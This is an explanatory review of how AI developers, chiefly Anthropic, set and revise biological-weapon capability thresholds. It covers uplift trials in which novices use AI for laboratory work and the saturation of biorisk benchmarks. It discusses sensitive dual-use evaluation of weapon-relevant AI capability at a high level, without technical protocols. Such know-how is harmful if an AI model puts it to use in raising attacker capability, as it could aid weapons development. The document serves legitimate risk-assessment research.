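Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, all its models needed at least a basic set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). To release a more capable model with only those safeguards, the company had to show that the model was well below the threshold for the next level, ASL-3. For biological and chemical weapons, that meant showing that the model couldn't significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use one.

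Anthropic required such a case to set out the most likely and most damaging threat models and to include strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. The case also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get sufficiently useful help from a version without safety training, and to include an informal forecast of how the results might change before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy would decide whether the case was good enough. If it wasn't, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

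Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic couldn't show that ASL-3 safeguards were unnecessary. Anthropic activated them in May 2025. Ho and Berg quote its explanation that this was a "precautionary and provisional action", taken because the model's knowledge had improved so much that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The safeguards included filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. The policy also required Anthropic to check that the model was far enough below the next threshold, CBRN-4.

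Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was unable to help a novice build a weapon. It hadn't found that the model could, but its policy treated either finding the same way. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic had warned that there might be a long period in which it couldn't rule the risk out even though models weren't demonstrably close to the threshold.

The safeguards also changed that month. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers whom ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main danger in biology was large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but the change made ASL-3 easier to meet just when the company needed to meet it.

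### The "zone of ambiguity"

Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic still didn't know whether its models had crossed the threshold. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends.

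The precautionary rule had worked for Anthropic's own safeguards, but the company had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Saying that nobody can rule out a danger is much less persuasive than demonstrating it.

The rule would also have become harder to comply with. The higher thresholds implied protection against attacks by states, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest level of security "currently not possible". Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop development if it couldn't show that a model was below such a threshold. According to GovAI's analysis, such serious consequences gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, which could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

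Under Version 3.0, less depends on whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover the overall level of risk as well as whether a model has crossed a threshold. The strongest protections became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt alone. If a model crosses CB-2, for instance, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, but security against states is only an industry recommendation.

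The GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first reacted rather negatively. They worried that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have either fallen behind its competitors or used an existing escape clause when the time came. They thought the escape clause would have created another bad incentive, to argue that a model added little risk even when it added a lot. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to commitments that the company wouldn't keep.

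They still object that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Version 3.0 required outside review of a risk report only if the company had heavily redacted the public version and the report covered a model that crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review, though Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't done so for the August report. The incentive GovAI described is therefore weaker, but it remains.

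### Rewriting the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has also changed the wording of the thresholds themselves. Its threshold for novel weapons has had three main versions.

| In force from | Who gets the help | What the model does | How bad the harm could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantially improves their ability to develop weapons | Not specified |
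| February 2026 | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Significantly helps them to make and use weapons | Far worse than COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces the world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic said the new wording in May would "better track the threat model of concern". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the newer threshold also covers less destructive ones. But the newer threshold counts fewer kinds of help. A model that made an expert team several times faster without replacing any specialist could have met the February wording, but it wouldn't meet the May wording.

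The timing invites suspicion because Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 the following month and concluded that it had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. Mowshowitz thought the evidence in the model's system card looked like considerable uplift, and that Anthropic had partly "moved some goalposts" by stressing the model's weaknesses in ideas and strategic judgement. He added that the company took the danger very seriously and put strict filters on everything biological.

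His wider objection is that a threshold can't restrain companies if they rewrite it as a model approaches it. A commitment made in advance is supposed to hold even when the company later thinks a case shouldn't count, and companies in a hurry to release models will find reasons not to count it. He says of such policies, "I no longer take such documents literally". If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he would expect the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. He would also expect the company to treat a model that seemed dangerous as if it had crossed the threshold, even if it technically hadn't.

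Mowshowitz wants thresholds to be much harder to change, especially when a release is pending. He doesn't want a total ban on relaxing them, because such a ban would lead companies to avoid setting strict ones. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions so far about what to release, but he objects that outsiders now have to rely on the companies' judgement, which the thresholds were meant to make unnecessary.

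Anthropic has a reasonable case that early wordings can be wrong. Version 3.0 defined the threshold for AI research as the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic had to clarify that it meant the rate of progress. In July it revised the threshold again to specify that a model would not cross it if AI greatly sped up research while overall progress stayed constant, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Such corrections may be necessary, but outsiders can't easily distinguish them from the rewriting that Mowshowitz objects to.

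There is no strong evidence that the new wording has produced a wrong verdict. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably hasn't crossed CB-2. But it finds the conclusion depends too much on the subjective judgement of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have been involved, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside group to check the conclusion before release.

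### Saying in advance what would change the verdict

An obvious remedy is to specify the tests and the passing scores before running the tests. Anthropic did this in its first policy, and its board approved the tests. It dropped this approach in October 2024 because fixed tests might miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

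Without such a rule, the evidence tends to favour the verdict that a model is below the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, explains why. No ethical test can show a model helping to build a real weapon from start to finish. Evaluators need evidence that a model comes close to that before they can conclude it has crossed CB-2, but they only have to point to one missing or uncertain step to conclude it hasn't. This bias can arise even when everybody acts in good faith.

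The post proposes adding warning levels below the main thresholds and tying them to things a company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often they have to correct it. The company would commit to the levels in advance. If a model reached one, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards or explain why it hadn't. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Mythos 5 even though it had concluded that the model was below CB-2 and no published rule required the change.

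A more modest remedy is to keep the verdict a matter of judgement but say what would change it. STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations, includes this requirement. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in 2025 after consulting experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and it began with chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it explain how each test relates to a threat, how the test was built and scored, how evaluators elicited the model's best performance, and how the model's results compare with those of people or other models. They must also explain how they reached their conclusion from the results, including which results would have led to a different one.

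Suppose a developer states before testing that it will no longer consider a model safe if the model beats the median expert on two of three named tests. The model beats the median expert on all three, but the developer still judges it safe because the tests turned out to be too easy. That judgment may be correct, and because of the earlier statement, readers can see that the developer changed its mind and can assess its reasons. Without that statement, they would see only three high scores and an argument that the tests were too easy.

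A developer that sets a threshold in advance, such as 95%, should also say whether only the score or its whole error bar has to be above it. On AusClinBench, that choice would determine the verdict for every score from 131 to 135.

A developer that knows the threshold, whether it is published or private, may stop trying to improve a model's performance if the score is safely below it. This is a reason to report the elicitation along with the score, as STREAM recommends.

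### Capability as a cost

Many of these difficulties come from asking whether a model can do something at all. Evaluators could instead estimate how many attempts, how much money and how much expert help a particular person would need to do it with the model, compared with doing it without. Almost any task becomes easier with more of these, so such an estimate may describe the danger better than a yes or no.

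A pass rate converts easily into a cost. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average, which comes to $500 at $10 each. If the attacker also has to spend $1,000 to check whether each attempt worked, the average rises to $50,500. The same pass rate can therefore be much more alarming in hacking than in laboratory work, where checking can cost far more. Estimating the attacker's money and time also lets evaluators compare capabilities with safeguards, since a filter that takes a week to get past adds a week to the attacker's work.

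Anthropic assumes that AI won't much affect well-resourced groups' ability to make known weapons, because they could make them anyway. Mowshowitz replies that making these weapons much easier to produce still matters. A yes-or-no threshold for whether a group can make a weapon would miss that change, because these groups already can.

But he also says that he isn't very worried about a model that makes people 1.42 times as effective. He worries about a tenfold acceleration, and most of all about people doing things that they previously couldn't do in any reasonable way. Those people have no sensible baseline to compare with. The binary description fits well when a novice who could never have built a weapon with the resources they had can now build one.

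Failed tests are just as hard to interpret when evaluators report the cost of a successful attack as when they report a pass/fail verdict. After ten failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the pass rate is 26%, so an attacker might need only four attempts on average. Evaluators can't report a high cost just because they haven't seen a success.

Measuring cost also doesn't remove the need for a cutoff, because the developer still has to decide when to add a safeguard. Anthropic's threshold for AI research already includes a cost cutoff, since a model has to be able to replace the research staff at no more than five times the competitive cost. A model that could do this at six times the cost would fall below the threshold, but would meet it if prices fell by one-sixth, even though its capabilities hadn't changed. This makes sense if the concern is how widely a company would use the model,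 but it means the developer has to track prices as well as test scores.

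## How is uplift to people measured?

In an uplift trial, one group of people uses an AI model and another uses an alternative, usually internet search. Both groups attempt the same task, and researchers compare the results. These trials matter because capability thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 concern what people could do with a model's help. A model's own test score doesn't measure whether a person can ask the right questions, notice bad advice and carry out good advice.

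*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity to estimate, or the direction of the effect. A claim that a model gives "fourfold uplift" could mean that people answered four times as many questions correctly or that they were four times as likely to finish an experiment. It also leaves out what the comparison group was using.

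### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. The trial tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had covered only short tasks.

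The researchers, most of them from a nonprofit called Active Site, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The participants represent a would-be attacker with some education and no laboratory skill, so the results don't apply directly to trained biologists.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. If participants had chosen their own group, the most motivated or able might have picked AI, and it would have been impossible to separate the effect of those traits from the effect of the model. With random assignment, any such differences between the groups are due to chance, which statistical analysis can account for.

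Both groups could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases, and could read online forums but not post in them. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the control group. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which group they were in.

The study had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three were the core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The fifth was to measure an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers used harmless materials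 and kept the tasks unconnected, so nobody came close to making anything dangerous.

Graders can favour one group without meaning to, so the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Two couriers with no role in the grading collected and mixed the samples, and participants went by pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf". Participants knew their own group, since there is no placebo for a chatbot, and this may have affected how hard they tried.

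Finally, a trial needs an endpoint, the result that will decide it. Hong and colleagues registered theirs in advance as the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks. Without such a commitment, researchers who measure many things can pick whichever one favours their hypothesis. The team did lower the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure after the trial had ended, because participants had received too little material to reach it. The researchers still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new figure to help either one.

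### The main result

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 would mean that it doubled people's chances of success.

With so few successes, luck could easily account for the gap. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by about 2.6. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio.

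| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Keeping cells alive | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval in the table includes 1. The AI group came closest to a clear advantage in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This result is weaker evidence than its significance suggests, because leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment created, and the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

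The trial had low statistical power, so it would probably have missed a real effect of moderate size. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. The median outside forecaster was also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

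A finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect. The upper end of the interval matters most for ruling out dangerous uplift. An upper end of 2.62 makes a fivefold improvement in novices' success implausible but leaves room for a doubling. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much uplift a developer considers dangerous.

### What an all-or-nothing endpoint can hide

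A participant who completed two of the three core tasks counted the same as one who never started. When hardly anyone in either group reaches the endpoint, the result doesn't show most of the differences between participants. Researchers call this a floor effect.

In a trial with three unrelated tasks, AI might raise the success rate on each from 40% to 50%. With 76 people in each group, about five would complete all three tasks without AI (6.4%) and nine or ten would do so with it (12.5%), a gap that chance could easily produce. Counting every completed task in the same trial would give about 91 of 228 without AI and 114 of 228 with it. Chance alone would produce such a large gap in AI's favour less than 2% of the time.

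Hong and colleagues looked for partial progress of this kind by dividing the four main tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final completion of the DNA task. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner at keeping cells alive.

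The count of 21 steps out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. A person who gives up at the second step also misses all the later ones, so an early lead carries forward. Some of the progress also led to mistakes. In the DNA task, people with AI sent in their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the control group.

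The paper's most quoted figure, a 1.42-fold effect, comes from another attempt to get around the floor effect. After the fact, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that pooled results from all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that interval and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

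The upper limit of 2.62 also appears in the main result, but this is a coincidence, since one figure is for a typical task and the other is for completing all three. A reader who sees only "1.42" may also mistake it for the trial's main finding, which was the 0.79 from the registered comparison. The researchers turned to the pooled analysis because the registered comparison had so little statistical power. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest a modest benefit that the trial was too small to establish.

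The strict endpoint makes sense if causing the harm requires every step. But the trial stopped after eight weeks, and an attacker could keep going. Participants who had got further by then might have been more likely to finish eventually.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

A later study of the same participants makes it less certain that their low completion rates support the view that hands-on skill is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

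They focused on one part of the DNA task that requires no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list and the right method for joining them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the correct ones, but only 12 produced the correct result. Those figures suggest that most people knew what to do but failed at the lab work.

The notebooks were evidence against this. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were the right ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had started with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the 21% from the original count.

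Models had often given wrong advice at this point, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. If all 60 people had received correct advice and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the right plan may also have worked more carefully. Still, a null result from 2025 may partly reflect model errors that developers have since fixed, whereas a lack of manual skill would have persisted.

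### Compared with what?

Every uplift figure depends on what the comparison group used. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with internet search alone, 20% with the best AI model of 2023, 30% with a model anyone can download, and 36% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 3.6-fold over search, 1.8-fold over the 2023 model, and 1.2-fold over the downloadable model.

All of these figures are correct, but they inform different decisions. The comparison with search measures the total uplift from AI. The comparison with 2023 models fits a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-2, which uses them as its baseline. The comparison with the downloadable model measures how much risk the developer would add by releasing the new one, and that added risk can look small even when both models are dangerous.

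Most trials give the control group internet search with AI blocked. This is now an artificial condition, because ordinary search engines put AI-written answers at the top of the page and researchers have to remove them. The control group's resources are more like the internet of several years ago than what an attacker without the new model would use today. These trials also don't compare the new model with the AI tools of 2023, which would require giving the control group those older models.

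The developer Reflection chose the narrower comparison for its model Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices each wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, and 17 people scored zero. Fewer people scored above zero with Beam, and the highest score with Beam was lower, which fits Reflection's aim of showing that the release would add little risk. But with so few scores above zero, the trial could hardly have distinguished the two models, whichever was more helpful, and Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant.

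### Trials on paper and on screen

Most uplift trials need no laboratory, because participants write plans or answer questions. The early trials found little uplift. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND compared teams planning a biological attack with and without help from models from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Anthropic has since run trials for several Claude models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology tasks done on a computer ("in silico"). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial for Amazon. Nearly all of these trials compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet.

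| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Answer questions about making a biological threat | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students; not significant |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the score |
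| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Biologists with PhDs | Write a protocol for reconstructing a virus | 1.97 times the score |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy (interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Biologists with PhDs | Write a virology protocol | Higher scores, but accounts differ on how much |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 non-experts | Plan attacks in four domains | Material uplift in one domain |

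Ranking the models by the last column would be a mistake, because ratios of scores, success rates and odds are different quantities. The 4.7-fold result that CSIS reported for another virology trial, for example, is a ratio of odds. If 10% of people could write a feasible protocol without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34% could with it, which is 3.4 times the success rate. If 50% could do it without AI, the same odds ratio would mean 82% could with it, which is only 1.6 times the success rate.

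A higher score may also leave the chance of success unchanged. *Section 2*, a digest of Anthropic's system card, reports that in the Mythos Preview trial, protocols written with the model's help had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. A protocol with either number of critical failures would not work. Rubric scores can therefore rise a lot when nobody has gained the ability to do the harmful thing, which is the opposite of the weakness of an all-or-nothing endpoint.

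The digest gives an average score of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for a condition labelled "agentic Mythos Preview", a 2.5-fold difference. Another summary of the same document gives 0.37 and 0.64, a 1.7-fold difference. The two summaries may describe different conditions within the trial. Until someone reconciles the figures, neither ratio is a safe basis for comparing Mythos Preview with earlier models.

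### A threshold set in advance

In the Claude Opus 4 trial, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan and gave the AI group a version of Claude without safeguards. The threshold was a fivefold improvement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Of the seven developers it examined, the institute credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

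The control group averaged 25%, so a 2.53-fold improvement means the AI group averaged about 63%. The improvement was about half the fivefold threshold, but each group had only eight to ten people, so a few unusually good or bad plans could have changed the result considerably.

Gupta and colleagues set more elaborate criteria before collecting data. They tested an unreleased Amazon model in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some people planned with AI from the start, some planned only with the internet, and others planned with the internet on the first day and revised their plans with AI on the second. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved AI graded each plan four to six times.

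An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Only the radiological scenario met all three conditions. Amazon then added training and filters aimed at the problem, and the same tests no longer showed material uplift.

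Requiring both kinds of improvement guards against false alarms, to which the revision test is prone. People who revised with AI had a second day to work on their plans, and no group spent a second day without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. But the requirement could also conceal a danger, because a model that greatly helped beginners but made existing plans worse would count as giving no material uplift. An attacker who starts from nothing needs only the first kind of help, and in at least one domain the two kinds of result moved significantly in opposite directions.

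The trial also shows why measuring a model's expertise is a poor substitute for measuring uplift. In every domain, graders rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level, from 19% of cases in biology to 69% in chemistry, yet neither biology nor chemistry showed material uplift.

### When people get in the model's way

Zhang and colleagues' fourfold improvement is the largest in the table and needs the most careful reading. Their novices worked for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks and could consult several models at once. Novices with AI beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may not show what they could do with more time.

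The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that people sometimes ignored good answers or asked poor questions. On a written test, a person can get most of the benefit by copying the model's answer, but in the laboratory someone still has to do physical work such as keeping cells alive. This may explain why the improvement was so much larger on written tests.

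The study also assigned participants in two different ways. It randomly assigned the 47 with a scientific or technical background to work with or without AI. The other ten answered most of the written questions and switched between the two conditions from one task to the next in a fixed order. Switching allows a comparison of each person's results with and without AI, but ten people are a small sample, however many questions they answer. What they learned from AI on one task may also have helped them on the next one without it.

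Hong and colleagues saw similar problems in the laboratory. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think the AI was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

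More practice with AI might not have helped, since participants who used it more heavily were not significantly more likely to keep cells alive. The clearest predictor of success was a test of non-verbal reasoning. Hong and colleagues suspect that beginners lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or think of the next question, and that using AI well takes more skill than a four-hour course can teach.

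A trial with ordinary users measures what ordinary users can achieve, which is the right quantity for some threat models but isn't an estimate of the worst case. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use the models, and other people may build tools that make the models easier to use. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an upper limit on the risk.

### The missing trials with experts

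If beginners gain little because they can't tell good advice from bad, people with training might gain more. The OpenAI trial is weak evidence for this, since its biologists improved more than its students, although neither improvement was statistically significant. The trials for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview also tested trained biologists, but only on writing protocols. None of these trials measured how much AI helps experts do laboratory work.

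This matters most for novel weapons, where the threshold concerns well-resourced expert teams. METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the laboratory trial, expects studies of such teams to be substantially harder. Experts are harder to recruit than students. A trial of novices can use an established procedure with a known correct result, but original research has no known result to grade against. The trials would also need stricter oversight, because experts who succeeded might produce something dangerous. METR wants researchers to start piloting designs now, so that they have time to improve them.

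### Results that arrive too late

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Participants received GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, but companies typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

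Staffing is a bigger obstacle than money, because four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model with participants who have already joined is fairly cheap.

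METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check how well the quick tests that companies give every model predict real uplift. Companies could rely on the quick tests between trials. This approach only works if a company can correct a mistake, for example by tightening the filters on a model it hosts. A company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. METR also advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them, since good filters take months to build.

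It is uncertain what a repeat of the laboratory trial would find with 2026 models. The analysis of the transcripts points to greater uplift, but Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made their predictions before that analysis appeared. If they are right, another trial with 150 people and the same endpoint would almost certainly be inconclusive again.

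The delay between testing and publication weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If the models of 2025 had clearly helped novices, it would be reasonable to assume that their successors do too. But the finding that they made little difference applies only to the models tested, which developers had replaced by the time the results were published.

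## What happens when models reach the top of the tests?

Trials with people take so long that companies rely on quick tests between trials, and the best models now pass most of these tests. As scores rise, evaluators first become unable to use them to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. If scores keep rising, evaluators also can no longer use them to tell strong models apart. People often call both problems "saturation", but they can occur years apart on the same test.

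### Why an easy question reveals so little

Item response theory, which exam designers have used for decades, is a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from passes and failures. In a common version, the two-parameter logistic model, the chance p that a test-taker passes a question is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of passing is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. If a is 1, a model passes 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and 95% when it is three units above.

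The information a question gives about a model's ability is a²p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a given a, evaluators learn most when the result is hardest to predict (p = 0.5). If a model is almost certain to pass, they learn very little from seeing it pass.

| Chance of passing | p(1 − p) | Questions needed to match 100 questions at 50% |
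|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, where a model with a 1% chance of passing also gives a value of 0.0099. This is why tests are poor at comparing models that fail nearly everything.

Near the top of a test, a large improvement in ability also raises the score only slightly. On questions of equal difficulty, a model that goes from 95% to 99% has gained as much ability as one that goes from 50% to 84%. With 100 questions, luck could easily explain a gap of four points but not one of 34. If a model passes every question, the formula gives no finite estimate of its ability, only a level that the model probably exceeds.

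Questions with high discrimination lose their value soonest as models improve. When a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a question with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1. Once the model's ability is two units above the difficulty of both questions, the one with a discrimination of 2 gives less information (0.07 compared with 0.10).

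Anthropic ran into this problem in April 2026, when it placed about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale, treating each benchmark much as the theory treats a question. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so the estimate of its ability had a wide margin of error.

### Reassurance goes first

Evaluators conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability if it scores below a threshold called the rule-out score. Once a model exceeds that score, the test no longer provides reassurance about it. The test saturates when evaluators can no longer use it to tell the leading models apart. Because the rule-out score can be far below the maximum, a test may remain useful for comparing models long after they have exceeded the rule-out score.

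On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Anthropic considers a score notable if it at least matches the expert average of 22.1%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, already matched the median virologist, according to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 48.3%, and Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in April 2026. The test had stopped providing reassurance about two years earlier, but it still showed a nine-point difference between two successive Anthropic models and left plenty of room for higher scores.

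### Biology

Models have less room left to improve on easier biology tests. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored around 87% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, where experts scored 60%. On ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, o3 scored 78% and experts averaged 79%. Ho and Berg concluded in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI that the publicly described biological-risk benchmarks had all saturated rapidly, including those whose designers had tried hard to base them on practical laboratory skills.

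Changing a test's format can give models room to improve again. OpenAI uses a version of ProtocolQA that asks for written answers instead of multiple choice. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on this version, below the expert baseline of 54%.

A test can stop providing reassurance well before it saturates, as the UK government's tests show. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, includes more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which PhD-level experts scored 38%. Models first beat the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best were about 60% above the expert score, which works out to a score of roughly 61%. The questions could therefore still separate models nearly two years after the experts fell behind.

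Anthropic's long virology tasks, in which an agent works through a complex design process, leave less room for improvement. Anthropic set the threshold for notable capability at 0.80 out of 1. On one task, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview 0.81, so the newer model crossed the threshold with a gain of only 0.02. On the other, they scored 0.91 and 0.94. Anthropic also left out the chemical and biological tests that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had saturated.

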